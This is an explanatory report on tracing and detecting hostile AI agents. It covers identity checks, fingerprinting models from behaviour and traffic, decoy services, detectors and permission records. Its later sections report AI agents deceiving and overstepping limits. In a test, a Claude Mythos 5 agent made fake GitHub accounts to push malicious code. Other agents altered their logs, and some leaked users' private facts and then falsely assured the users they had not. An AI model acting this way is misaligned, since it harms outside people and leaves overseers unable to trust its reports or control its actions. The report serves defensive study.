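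Experience in banking suggests that reporting rules achieve little without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Reports then increased sharply, but customers also became more evasive.

Lighter checks on every cloud customer would be more relevant to AI operators. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to introduce them in 2021, and its Bureau of Industry and Security announced a proposal in January 2024. The proposal would have required US cloud firms and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programmes. Slack, Duffy and colleagues point out in *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* that it defined cloud services broadly enough to include proxies, content delivery networks and the services that translate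 domain names into IP addresses. Intruders often use such services to hide their location. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule.

The bureau instead issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, Macau or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

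The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. A GPU that does 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so the limit equals about 750 of them. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls this notably low, but the thousand agents would need only a fifteenth of it. Even the 550 GPUs in the calculation that includes reading would be below the limit. The limit applies to the combined use of all the covered companies at a data centre, so a small group's use could count towards the total without anyone singling it out.

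The rule may not survive in full. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had advised that its export rules did not cover sales of computing power, and had supported a bill to give it authority over them. The bill has not become law.

Even strict identity checks may not produce the name an investigator needs. A stolen key leads to its owner, and a shell company may lead to a hired director. When an AI acts on no one's instructions, the customer may be a respectable company that doesn't know what its agents are doing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's own, so a perfect identity check on whoever paid for their computing would have identified OpenAI. That would have been useful to Hugging Face, but it would not have given anyone a reason to look before the attack.

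### Lawful access and privacy

Investigators in the United States need legal authority to get most of these records from a provider. The main law, the Stored Communications Act, broadly requires a subpoena for basic details such as a subscriber's name and means of payment, a court order for more detailed records of use, and a warrant for the content of messages. It makes exceptions for emergencies that threaten someone's life. Providers can also act on what they find themselves, and Anthropic says it shares intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate. Anthropic also publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for its data.

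The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have gone further by making cloud firms check every user's documents to learn who was foreign. For foreign users, firms would have had to keep names, addresses, card numbers and the time and IP address of every login, and hand these over on demand. They would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training a large model with potential for malicious hacking. In *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, argued that the Stored Communications Act forbids such disclosures without a subpoena or other legal process. It asked the department to drop the reporting duty, restrict it to firms outside the Act or explain how it could be reconciled with the Act. It also asked the department to make firms keep less data, for less time.

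Egan and Heim's scheme addresses some of this because it uses totals that cloud firms already have, does not inspect customers' code or data, and would affect only a handful of very large customers. These are good reasons for a high threshold, but to find the thousand agents within 90 days, the government would have to lower it from 10²⁵ operations to about 8 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the original figure. Many more ordinary companies would then face the full checks, and each would be a possible false alarm.

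A government that can demand the results of identity checks is more intrusive than a company enforcing its own terms, so the fact that providers already examine their customers' text for signs of misuse doesn't show that the checks would add little intrusion. It also doesn't answer CDT's concern about how long the data would be stored. Stored data could be stolen, and a database of every cloud customer's documents and card numbers would attract the same groups that steal AI keys.

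Requests about a single account avoid much of this conflict. If a victim's logs contain an API key or the address of a rented machine, investigators can ask a court to order the company that issued it to hand over that customer's records. US law also lets them require the provider to preserve the records for 90 days while they apply. But if the victim takes four months to discover the break-in, the provider may already have deleted the activity logs and kept only the invoices, which would show that someone rented 50 GPUs but not what the agents did with them.

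## How well can a model be recognised from its behaviour and its traffic?

Investigators can't ask a model provider for its records until they know which provider to ask. A victim's logs may contain no key or address that identifies the provider, but investigators may still be able to tell from the intruder's behaviour which model it ran on. In several experiments in 2025 and 2026, researchers identified the right model or product about nine times out of ten, and sometimes every time. They chose from short lists of known candidates under conditions they controlled, so these results are close to a best case.

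### Why models have habits

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, so the same input then gives nearly the same probabilities for the next token every time. The software usually picks a token at random according to those probabilities, so two runs rarely produce identical text, but the model's tendencies show up over many runs. If one model starts 60% of its log entries with "Change window" and another starts 5% of them that way, a single such entry favours the first model by 12 to 1. Models also have tendencies in how they act, such as whether they retry a refused login at once or look for another way in.

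*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's habits of wording, organisation and detail its "accent". It cites an earlier experiment in which a classifier told the models of five companies apart from text alone, with 97% accuracy.

The harness adds its own patterns of behaviour. It may stop any command that runs longer than a set time, run several commands at once or one after another, and retry a failed request after a fixed delay. These rules are in the harness's code, so they mostly stay the same when the customer switches models. An outsider sees the combined behaviour of the model and the harness, and often can't tell which produced a particular pattern.

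### Recognising agents that browse the web

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models each do 1,050 tasks using the same harness. The models answered questions by searching Wikipedia or looked for products on Amazon, while a script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, key presses and their timing. The researchers trained classifiers on half the tasks and tested them on a quarter.

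They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if the classifier finds most of a model's visits and is usually right when it names that model. The highest score, 96%, was for one model on one set of questions. The average over all models and tasks was about 75%, and the lowest score for any model was 45%. Guessing among 14 models would be right about 7% of the time, so the method clearly works, but the headline figure of 96% overstates its reliability.

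The classifier also needs a fairly long visit. Its average score was 27% after ten recorded events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100. It relied most on timing, such as how long an agent paused before its first action and how much its pauses varied. These pauses may partly reflect the computers that run the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues got similar results when they changed the serving software for three models, but they didn't vary the type or location of the chips.

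Changing the harness lowered the classifier's score much more. A classifier trained on visits through one harness did little better than chance on visits through another. Training it on both brought the average score back up to between 74% and 81%. An investigator therefore needs samples of each model running in the harness the intruder used, or a similar one.

Two other experiments recognised agent products, which come with their own harnesses, and did even better. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) ran seven products 1,000 times each on a website they had built. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements gave an F1 score of 99.9%. They traced some of these habits to the products' source code. Skyvern, for example, inserts most of a long text at once and types only the last 20 characters, with a programmed gap of 10 milliseconds between keys. Browser details, such as screen size and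 fonts, gave only about 80%, because three of the products looked identical when run on the same computer.

Kang and colleagues tested six products, running each 30 times, and identified every visit correctly from behaviour on the page. Request timing alone gave 86% accuracy. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents looked almost the same at the network level but could be told apart by their mouse movements and key presses.

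These near-perfect scores probably come from an easier test. Products differ in their code as well as their models, and both teams trained and tested their classifiers on repeated visits to the same pages. Kang's team trained on 29 visits by each product and tested on the thirtieth. If the visits were independent, no errors in 180 visits would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 1.7%, but 30 repetitions of one set of instructions are not independent. Lugoloobi's team found that a classifier trained on one task did poorly on another, even on the same website. Neither product study tested whether a classifier would still work after product updates.

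### Decoys that make an intruder write

A company under attack may see only an intruder's requests and commands, not how it scrolls through a page. These may be short and much the same from one intruder to another. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoy services that give an agent something only if it reveals something about itself. One decoy imitates a store of passwords and keys for electrical substations. To connect, an agent has to state which model it runs on, as if this were a normal technical requirement. To get the keys, it then has to write short documents, such as an entry in an operator's log.

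The researchers tested the decoys with 15 models, most of them in each of three harnesses. They ran six attacks for each pairing of model and harness, varying the goal between finding weaknesses, copying data and getting in quietly. An investigator guessing at random among the 15 models would be right about 7% of the time.

| Evidence | How often it gave the right model |
|---|---|
| The name the agent stated | 84–90% |
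| The agent's writing alone | 36–54% |
| The stated name, or the writing if there was no valid name | 90–92% |

Most of the 90% therefore comes from agents naming their own models. They did so in 89% of runs, although they also gave at least one false name in 32%. One agent running on Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 41 names. The false names were mostly placeholders or retired models, so the researchers kept a list of these and accepted the first plausible name that wasn't on it.

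The ranges in the table include tests on goals and harnesses that were absent from the classifier's training data, which makes them more convincing than a test on repeated visits to the same pages. But the researchers had an AI system design and refine the decoys by trying them on models from the same panel, so the decoys may work less well on models that were not used in this process.

The experiment also shows how quickly a detection method can go out of date. Reworr and Volkov's 2024 honeypot relied on hidden instructions that a language model might obey. Pasquini's team tried a published instruction of this kind on five models. None of the 30 runs produced the agent's real model name, and every agent recognised the instruction as attempted manipulation. The decoy's ordinary-looking question produced the real name in 14 of 15 runs.

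### From a page of text to a name

The method for recognising a model from its writing is simple enough to follow by hand:

1. The investigator collects everything the agent wrote in its own words and leaves out fixed values such as site names.
2. A program splits the words into overlapping sequences of two to five characters. "Rollback", for example, contains "ro", "rol", "roll" and "rollb".
3. Each sequence gets a number, which is higher if the sequence is frequent in this text and lower if it is common in everyone's texts.
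4. These numbers form a vector, which is simply a long list with one place for each sequence. The program averages the vectors of all the agent's texts to get a single vector, f.
5. For each known model, the program has a template, T, which is the average vector from a few attacks that the researchers ran with that model.
6. The program subtracts the average of all the reference attacks, μ, from both vectors and measures how closely their directions agree.

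The last step uses cosine similarity:

**similarity = (f − μ) · (T − μ) / (|f − μ| × |T − μ|)**

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, and the vertical bars mean a vector's length. The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The table gives an invented example with only three sequences.

| | "roll" | "veri" | "noti" | After subtracting the average |
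|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all reference attacks | 4 | 3 | 5 | |
| Intruder | 7 | 2 | 3 | 3, −1, −2 |
| Model A | 6 | 3 | 3 | 2, 0, −2 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | 4 | −1, 2, −1 |

For model A, the numerator is 3 × 2 + (−1) × 0 + (−2) × (−2) = 10 and the lengths are √14 and √8, so the similarity is about 0.94. For model B, it is about −0.33, so the program picks model A. Without subtracting the average, the similarities would have been 0.99 and 0.77, because all log entries in English have much in common.

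Pasquini's team tried more elaborate methods, but none did better overall. The method also needs only a few sample attacks, and no retraining, to add a new model. But some models write too much like others for the method to tell them apart. It recognised Grok 4.6 from writing alone in 81% of runs and GLM-5.3 in 21%.

### Recognising the harness

An agent's writing reveals little about its harness, so Pasquini's team built another decoy to test how the harness behaves. The decoy leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds to see whether and when the harness gives up within that time. It also displays credentials in several formats. Some harnesses hide parts of certain secrets before the model sees them, so if an agent later tries to log in with a shortened password, that suggests which harness it is using.

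The researchers wrote their rules in advance from the source code of about 20 harnesses, then tested them on four and identified the right harness in 92% of runs. Strict rules gave an answer in only 44% of runs, and all of those answers were right. Most of the other correct answers relied on signs that the model could have produced itself, for example by setting its own time limit. The researchers ran one of the four harnesses, Claude Code, only with Claude Opus 5, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. Developers can also change a harness's time limit in any new version, which would make a rule based on the old limit wrong.

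### When agents hide what they are

Pasquini's team also instructed six models to give a false name. The models did so in 92% of runs, and the stated name was right in only 8%, down from 95%. Recognition from writing fell only slightly, from 81% to 77%. The 81% is well above the 54% in the main experiment, perhaps because this one used fewer models and a single goal, so the small drop is more informative than the level.

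The combined method also failed, because it accepted any plausible name. Its accuracy rose from 8% to 79% when the researchers accepted a name only if they had reference samples for that model, and relied on the writing otherwise. This worked because all the false names in the test belonged to models without reference samples. It would not help if the false name belonged to a model with reference samples.

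The agents had instructions to hide their names, but nobody told them to write differently. The experiment therefore shows that a model can be recognised by its writing style when it hides its name, but not when it also tries to change that style. Lugoloobi's team came closer to testing deliberate changes in behaviour. On one set of shopping tasks, they told every agent to follow the same fixed procedure, and the classifier's score fell from 92% to 44%. After retraining on such visits, the classifier scored 96%. Random delays had a similar effect, and again the classifier largely recovered. But the researchers knew exactly what they had changed and had plenty of labelled examples for retraining, whereas an investigator facing an unknown operator would have neither.

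### What encrypted traffic reveals

Other observers can see an agent's connections but not its words or clicks. These observers include internet carriers, employers who run an office network, and intelligence services with access to a cable. Encryption hides the content of a connection, but not the size and timing of its packets, the small units in which networks carry data.

In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what such an observer could learn from the traffic between a user and an agent. An agent that makes pictures sends some text describing the picture, pauses while it draws, then sends a large burst of data. One that searches the web produces a burst when it retrieves pages and another when it summarises them. The researchers divided each connection into short slices of time, measured the number of packets and the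 amount of data in each slice, and trained a neural network on the results.

The network could tell 50 agents apart with an average F1 score of 86.6%, and five kinds of activity with 94.1% accuracy. For the typical agent, the score stayed above 80% when the traffic included agents the network had never seen. The agents were applications built for particular jobs, such as searching the literature or writing code, so the experiment doesn't show that an observer could recognise the model underneath.

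It does show that the traffic can reveal something about the user. Zhang and colleagues simulated 3,306 people who used agents suited to their occupations, and sorted the occupations into 12 categories. The method's top three guesses included the right category 73.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses. This is ordinary pattern-of-life analysis, with visits to agents in place of visits to buildings. If a person directs an AI operator, the mix of agents they use might reveal something about them even when the operator's timetable does not.

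Whisper Leak, an attack that Microsoft researchers described in November 2025, lets an observer guess the topic of a chatbot conversation from the size and timing of the packets. It works because many chatbots send their answers piece by piece as the model writes them, so the packets closely follow the text. Zhang's team had thought that a plain chatbot's traffic would reveal little beyond the length and frequency of conversations, which now seems too optimistic. Like Zhang's method, Whisper Leak targets what the user is doing and doesn't identify a principal by name.

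The victim of an intrusion usually can't use either method, because it sees only the traffic between the intruder's machine and its own. The traffic that both methods need passes between the intruder's machine and the model, or between the principal and the agent. If an operator runs its model on the same machine as its harness, there is no model traffic on the network.

A carrier is better placed but has to search a vast amount of other traffic. If one connection in 10,000 came from the target agent, a method that caught 87% of those and raised a false alarm on 1% of the rest would produce more than 100 false alarms for each real find. Some of these would be hard to remove by studying behaviour more closely. Canale and Soulis argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service unrelated to AI. In their tests on a single workstation, two rules based only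 on running programs and their connections flagged every twin. Their own detector flagged none, because it also checked which service was at the other end.

### What an agent's choices reveal

An agent's actions can also show what it has read. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had each agent learn a private fact about its user during a task on one website, then do a second task on another. The second website offered several options that matched possible versions of that fact and at least one general option that revealed nothing. The user had told the agent not to give personal details to any website, and the general option was always enough to complete the task.

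In one example, an agent reads in a trade union's records that the user is the union's minutes secretary. It then registers the user for a community event and can do so through one of several organisations or as an individual. Agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching organisation in 90.3% of sessions. Across all 20 kinds of private fact, six models and 9,760 sessions, agents that knew the fact revealed it 61.1% of the time.

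An investigator could use such a choice to connect two visits. If 5% of other visitors would have registered through that union, the choice would have a likelihood ratio of about 18 (90.3/5) in favour of the visitor being an agent that had read the union's records, even if the agent used a different account on each site. In an intrusion, an agent might leave a similar trace if it finds a supplier's name in one company's files and then targets that supplier.

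However, a choice can match a private fact by chance, or because the model prefers that option anyway, so Shahriar and colleagues also ran sessions in which the agent had not learned the fact. An investigator would need a similar comparison and would have to know what the agent might have read. The second website in the experiment also offered options that closely fitted the fact, and an intruder's next target may not offer such options.

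Asking the agent would be a poor substitute, because in 34.5% of the sessions in which agents revealed the fact, they afterwards assured the user that they had not disclosed anything. Agents that had written in their own notes that they must not share the fact still revealed it 56.7% of the time.

### How far a match can be trusted

All the experiments that identify models do best when the true model is among the candidates. Suppose the 15 models in Pasquini's panel carried out 60% of real attacks, and the method identified the right one in 90% of those. If it always chose the closest candidate, it would be wrong about the other 40% of attacks, so it would be right in only 54% of attacks overall.

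An investigator can reduce this problem by refusing to name a model when no template is close enough, but that is harder than choosing the nearest one. Lugoloobi's team left each model out of the training data in turn and tested whether the classifier flagged it as unfamiliar. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, most models scored above 0.6 and the best result was 0.84. Seed-2.0-Lite had the highest score of any model when it was included in the training data, but when it was left out it scored below 0.5 on three of the four sets of tasks. The classifier tended to mistake it for one of the models in the training data.

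An agent can name a model that the investigator has never tested, so a stated name doesn't have this limitation. In a small trial on the open internet, the decoys recorded an attacker identified as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the experiment. But nobody outside the operation could confirm the identification.

The reference samples also go out of date quickly. Lugoloobi's panel of 14 models and Pasquini's panel of 15 appeared about six months apart and have no model in common, partly because Lugoloobi's team needed models that could read screenshots and partly because companies release new models so often. Anyone who wanted to recognise current models would have to run sample attacks with each new release in every popular harness.

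Even a reliable match identifies only a model, which may have millions of users, so it is most useful for deciding whom to ask next. If the intruder ran on a model that only its developer and a few cloud firms offer, investigators know which companies may hold the account records. If it ran on a model with public weights, such as many of those in Pasquini's panel, the match doesn't point to any particular company.

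In one real campaign, the security company Palo Alto Networks identified both the model, DeepSeek, and the harness, Hermes Agent. According to Pasquini and colleagues, it learned this from session logs and configuration files that the attacker had accidentally left exposed. Such files can also contain the principal's instructions, which show what the principal wanted. A fingerprint can't show this, because the same model in the same harness will produce much the same fingerprint whether the principal is breaking into a company or testing the company's defences at its request.

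## Can a hostile agent be told from the lawful agents around it?

Analysts can tell a hostile agent from lawful ones with the same fingerprint only if it behaves differently. The baseline assumption is that normal behaviour is stable and distinct enough for the difference to show. Lawful agents weaken both parts of this assumption, because they do many things that once marked an intruder and their behaviour can change with every model release.

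### Why a baseline needs a stable population

A baseline is an estimate of how often innocent people or machines show a given warning sign. If that rate changes after analysts measure it, they will misjudge every later alarm.

Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and intruders control two of them. In a typical week, a security rule flags half of the computers they control and 0.1% of the rest, which gives one real alarm and about ten false ones. Then 2,000 employees install coding agents, and the rule flags 5% of those employees' computers each week. The intruders behave as before, but the false alarms rise to about 108 a week and the likelihood ratio drops from 500 to 46.

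Analysts who know which computers run agents can keep one baseline for those computers and another for the rest. An alarm still has a likelihood ratio of 500 on a computer without an agent, but only 10 on a computer with one. Many companies don't have a list of which computers run agents, though. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's estimate that security teams see only about a third of the AI tools in use in their organisations.

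A baseline for agents also goes out of date faster than one for people. Employees change their habits at different times, so the changes largely average out, but a new release can alter thousands of agents on the same day. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) notes that a model's behaviour may change while its public name stays the same, so analysts may not know that their baseline is out of date. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) simulates a similar problem among human employees, whose normal behaviour changes once, as it might after a merger or a move to a new computer system. The delay in finding the insider stayed within bounds, but earlier changes led to more false alarms.

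Comparing agents with each other may help. If every agent on one product changes on the same day, a new release is the likely cause, whereas a change in a single agent deserves a closer look. This works only if analysts can watch many agents that do similar work.

### Lawful agents that set off alarms

The most direct evidence about lawful agents comes from companies that describe their own data and sell products to control the problem.

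Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports which of the security company's rules coding agents triggered on customers' Windows computers during seven days in June 2026. Among rules that block an action, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the hits, counted per machine, and those against running suspicious programs for 28.8%. Hits on rules that only record an action were mostly for evading defences (38.5%) and remote control (34.0%).

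In one case, an agent automating a web browser decrypted saved browser data, as a password thief would. In another, an agent tried to download the Python programming language from its official website. When the security software blocked one Windows download tool, the agent tried variations and then switched to a different tool. Sophos notes that switching methods this way used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script. Sophos has also had to narrow a rule more than five years old, because agents now write commands in a style the rule was meant to catch in malicious code.

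Sophos describes the data as a first pass and says the shift is not yet large. It gives shares but no counts, so the figures don't show how many false alarms a typical agent causes. Sophos also inferred from context that most of the activity was harmless, and in one case it couldn't confirm what the agent was trying to do.

Records of an agent's session may not show whether an intruder was directing it. Elastic, another security company, investigated a session in July 2026 in which Claude Code had made a program on an employee's Mac reachable from the internet, logged in to it through the new public address and installed software to keep the connection alive. The program seemed to report advertising costs, so the owner may simply have wanted to check it from elsewhere, but an intruder could have left the same records. The commands included the Russian word for "check", which is equally consistent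 with a Russian intruder and a Russian-speaking employee. Elastic advises analysts to reconstruct the whole session and write down both explanations.

Snowflake, a data company, had people review 610 of its own agent sessions that its detector had flagged.

| Reviewers' finding | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed misuse, or an agent exceeding its task | 21 | 3.4% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |
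| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

Even if every unsettled case were real, the yield would be only 8%. Most of the false alarms came from work such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. A company with many engineers probably has more of this work than most, so the yield might be higher elsewhere. Snowflake warns that these figures do not measure accuracy in normal use. They also don't measure how many hostile sessions the detector missed, because the reviewers saw only flagged sessions.

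### What network traffic shows

An observer outside the company usually sees only encrypted traffic. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested how much this traffic reveals about an agent's work. They recorded 3,114 runs on 20 tasks. Seventeen were ordinary jobs such as fixing software or answering questions. In the other three, agents wrote attack code, tried to escape a restricted environment or broke into a practice website. They then tested 13 existing traffic analysis methods on 189 benign runs and 20 malicious ones.

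All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a method that never raised an alarm would have scored 90.4% by being right about all 189 benign runs. Recall, the share of malicious runs that a method catches, is more informative, and it was below 50% for seven of the 13.

| Method | Accuracy | Malicious runs caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never raise an alarm | 90.4% | 0 | 0 |
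| AWF | 90.4% | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | 92.3% | 4 | 0 |
| TFusion | 93.3% | 6 | 0 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | 97.6% | 17 | 2 |

Four methods caught almost every break-in at the practice website but no attack-code or escape runs. Scanning and probing a website produces distinctive traffic, but attack code is dangerous because of its content, which encryption hides. Four other methods did fairly well on all three tasks, so even encrypted traffic contains some signal. Li and colleagues think that signal could come from repeated attempts to get around restrictions and extra calls to the model.

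Deep Fingerprinting's recall was 85%, but the test included only 20 malicious runs, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 62% to 97%. The methods had also trained on other runs of the same 20 tasks, which made the test easier than real use. If fewer than 1% of real runs were hostile, most of Deep Fingerprinting's alarms would be false.

A more basic problem is that the benign tasks included no authorised attack on a website. The methods therefore learned to distinguish website attacks from other work, which is easier than distinguishing an intruder from a hired tester. The practice website exists for people to attack lawfully, and an agent doing so with permission would have produced much the same traffic.

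The methods were also poor at identifying what the agents were doing. They picked the right one of five broad kinds of work in 43.1% to 72.7% of runs. Eight of the methods also tried to sort individual actions, such as a search or a login attempt, into 47 groups. Those eight were right 35.5% to 46.2% of the time and did much worse on rare actions, which are often the ones an analyst most wants to notice.

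### Can logs reveal intent?

Canale and Soulis argue that a tool's authorisation depends on identity and policy and can't be determined from its behaviour. Their detector could distinguish an agent from software that behaved the same way only because the two connected to different services. That difference can disappear, because a hired tester and an intruder may use the same model through the same provider.

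Hans, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Security Logs to ATT&CK Insights*, are more optimistic about inferring an attacker's strategy from logs. Trained security professionals spent two days attacking a simulated company network while Suricata, a program that monitors network traffic, recorded their connections. A language model grouped the log entries into actions and matched each to a tactic in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The researchers compared the results with tactics a model had inferred from the attackers' own notes.

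For all participants, the notes supported a high share of the tactics inferred from the logs (precision). The share of tactics in the notes that were also found in the logs (recall) was notably lower and varied between participants. Hans and colleagues plot these scores for each participant but give no overall figure. They report that the model detected more than 90% of the early phases visible from the network, but far fewer of the later steps that take place inside a computer, such as stealing credentials.

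This is good evidence that logs can show what stage an attack has reached. It is weaker evidence about goals, partly because language models produced both sets of tactics and may have made the same mistakes. The results also may not hold for AI operators, because the attackers were people.

The experiment doesn't contradict Canale and Soulis, because all the participants had permission to attack the network. Their logs were full of hostile tactics that could not have shown the exercise was lawful. "Intent" covers both what someone is trying to do next and whether they have any right to do it. Analysts can often infer the next step from logs, but they need evidence from another source to establish permission.

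### What an organisation can check

An organisation that runs an agent can usually find out what the agent was asked to do. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector, AlignmentCheck, that shows a language model the user's request and the agent's actions and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a summary of a work ticket. If the agent then reads secret login keys and contacts a website, the mismatch with the request is suspicious, although either action might be normal in another session.

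Comparing an agent's actions with its task works best when an outsider has hijacked the agent or the agent has exceeded its instructions. If an employee tells an agent to steal data, the theft matches the task, so the comparison won't reveal it. A broad or aggressive task also makes it hard to tell which actions fall outside it. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff knew their agents were taking a hacking test, so they didn't think scanning the internal network was far enough outside the task to justify stopping the run.

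Judging a whole sequence of actions can expose an attack whose individual steps look harmless. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (2026) describes attacks in which an agent reads several sensitive items in a row and then sends a single message, or moves gradually from low-risk tools to high-risk ones. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security company AttackIQ similarly recommends looking at what happened before and after an attempted access, since an attacker often has to complete one step before starting the next. But such detectors need to know what normal sequences look like. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026), a system called TraceAegis had a reported F1 score above 94% but needed labelled templates for each scenario.

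Records of permissions and relationships can help explain actions when their sequence leaves the purpose unclear. *DriftNet* (2026) gives the example of an agent that forwards a document. This may be routine cooperation or theft, depending on whether the recipient is one of the user's known contacts, and the text of the action doesn't show that. Snowflake drew a similar lesson from its review and now wants its system to record who owns an agent, who authorised it and what they asked for before anyone escalates an alarm.

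Uber has combined these kinds of evidence in a system that covers more than 7,200 computers and 10,000 agent sessions a day. It collects the user's request, the agent's reasoning and its actions. A quick check picks out suspicious sessions, and a second model investigates them using the company's policies and the source code of the agent's tools. In a test by Li, Hu and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, the system caught 28 of 42 attacks with no false alarms in 260 benign tasks. Three rival detectors each caught 8 to 17 attacks and raised 30 to 40 false alarms.

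Even with all this context, analysts judged 49% of the system's alerts in daily use to be false, often because a harmless session was long and complicated. Another 17% were correct but the activity wasn't malicious, mostly because Uber's own security testers had set them off. A list of authorised tests could have settled many of those quickly. The other 34% were real problems, most often exposed credentials, which can happen without a hostile agent.

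The test supports checking permissions less strongly than Uber's daily experience does. When the researchers removed the system's access to company policies, it caught about as many attacks as before, probably because most of the attacks broke obvious rules. It also caught only one of five attacks that abused permissions, though five is too few to draw a firm conclusion.

### Why an intelligence service gains less

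A national intelligence service watching from outside has little of this evidence.

| Evidence | What the organisation has | What an outside service usually has |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The user's request | A guess based on the agent's actions |
| Whole sequence | Logs of the session from start to finish | Fragments from a cable, a server or a victim |
| Permission | Contracts, access rights and a manager to ask | Nothing, unless the target or the agent's owner cooperates |

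Even an organisation's own records can be unreliable. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that methods for analysing an agent's actions depend on the agent's cooperation and on complete records. Some of the agents in the July 2026 attack altered their records. The problem is worse for a service that sees only fragments. It may see an agent send a large file abroad but miss the request, an hour earlier, to back up the company's data.

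The agent's owner may also be the wrong organisation to ask. An agent that works for a foreign state's hackers is doing its assigned task with its superiors' approval, so it is authorised according to its owner's records. The target's consent is what matters, and the target often knows whether it gave it. Hugging Face knew without a behavioural baseline that it had not given anyone permission to take over its servers.

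A service may therefore learn more from asking the apparent victim than from studying the agent's behaviour for longer. But asking takes time and can reveal what the service can see. Snowflake's reviewers could look up the original request and the evidence of authorisation for each of their 610 sessions. With the same yield, a service would have to question other organisations about 610 sessions to confirm 21, and some of them would be abroad or unwilling to answer.

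## Which ties to people, money and equipment remain?

An intelligence service that can't tell a hostile AI agent from lawful ones by its behaviour may still be able to trace what the agent gets from others. The agent doesn't need social contacts, but it needs a machine to run on and may also need money, goods or somebody's permission. Whoever supplies these may keep a record, so analysts could try to build their graph from exchanges instead of social contacts.

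| What the operator obtains | Record that may arise | Who holds it | What could join it to other records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's help | Messages, job postings, the helper's own memory | Online platforms and the helper | An email address, a phone number, the payment for the job |
| Money | Transfers, card charges, cryptocurrency transactions | Banks, card companies, currency exchanges | A card, a bank account, a wallet address |
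| Machines and hosting | Sign-ups, rentals, logins, chip purchases | Hosting firms and hardware sellers | An internet address, an access key, a serial number |
| Physical goods or access | Orders, deliveries, visitor logs, camera footage | Shops, couriers, building owners | A delivery address, the person who collected the goods |

### People who help without knowing it

In July 2026, an AI agent running on Claude Mythos 5, a restricted Anthropic model, tried for 34 hours to win a stranger's help during a hacking test at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes how the agent, which was supposed to break into a simulated network, tried to insert malicious code into a real, unrelated open-source project. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) explains that the project's name happened to match a keyword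 in the exercise, and the agent wrongly expected an automatic update to carry the code into the simulated network.

The agent needed one of the project's maintainers to approve the change. It opened accounts under false identities on GitHub, the website that hosted the project. It used one account to offer the code together with a genuine bug fix, and a second to pose as a user who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. From the first account, it then thanked the second for its independent verification. When a bystander warned that the code was malicious, the agent replied, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The maintainer rejected the change.

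The agent also did its own pattern-of-life analysis. It checked when its target had contributed code to estimate when that person would be online.

GitHub had records of this campaign's sign-ups and public discussion, a file-transfer service had records of five transfers the agent sent under invented names, and the recipients had the messages. An analyst with all of these could suspect that one operator controlled both accounts, because the accounts were new and supported each other in the same discussion. Internet addresses would have helped less, since the agent used intermediaries such as Tor, an anonymity network whose addresses many unrelated people share.

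AISI ran the challenge 122 times and found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, mostly by this one agent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%) as having affected real people or organisations. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary use because AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the providers' filters against hacking, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI also doesn't know when the agent understood that the people were real. The case is good evidence that an agent can invent accomplices without being told to, though it gives little indication of how often this would happen.

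### People who know they are doing a job

Other helpers know they are doing a job but may not know who it is for. In a test before GPT-4's release in 2023, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, to solve a puzzle meant to keep out programs. It claimed to have poor eyesight. Researchers operated the website for the model, so this mainly tested its ability to persuade.

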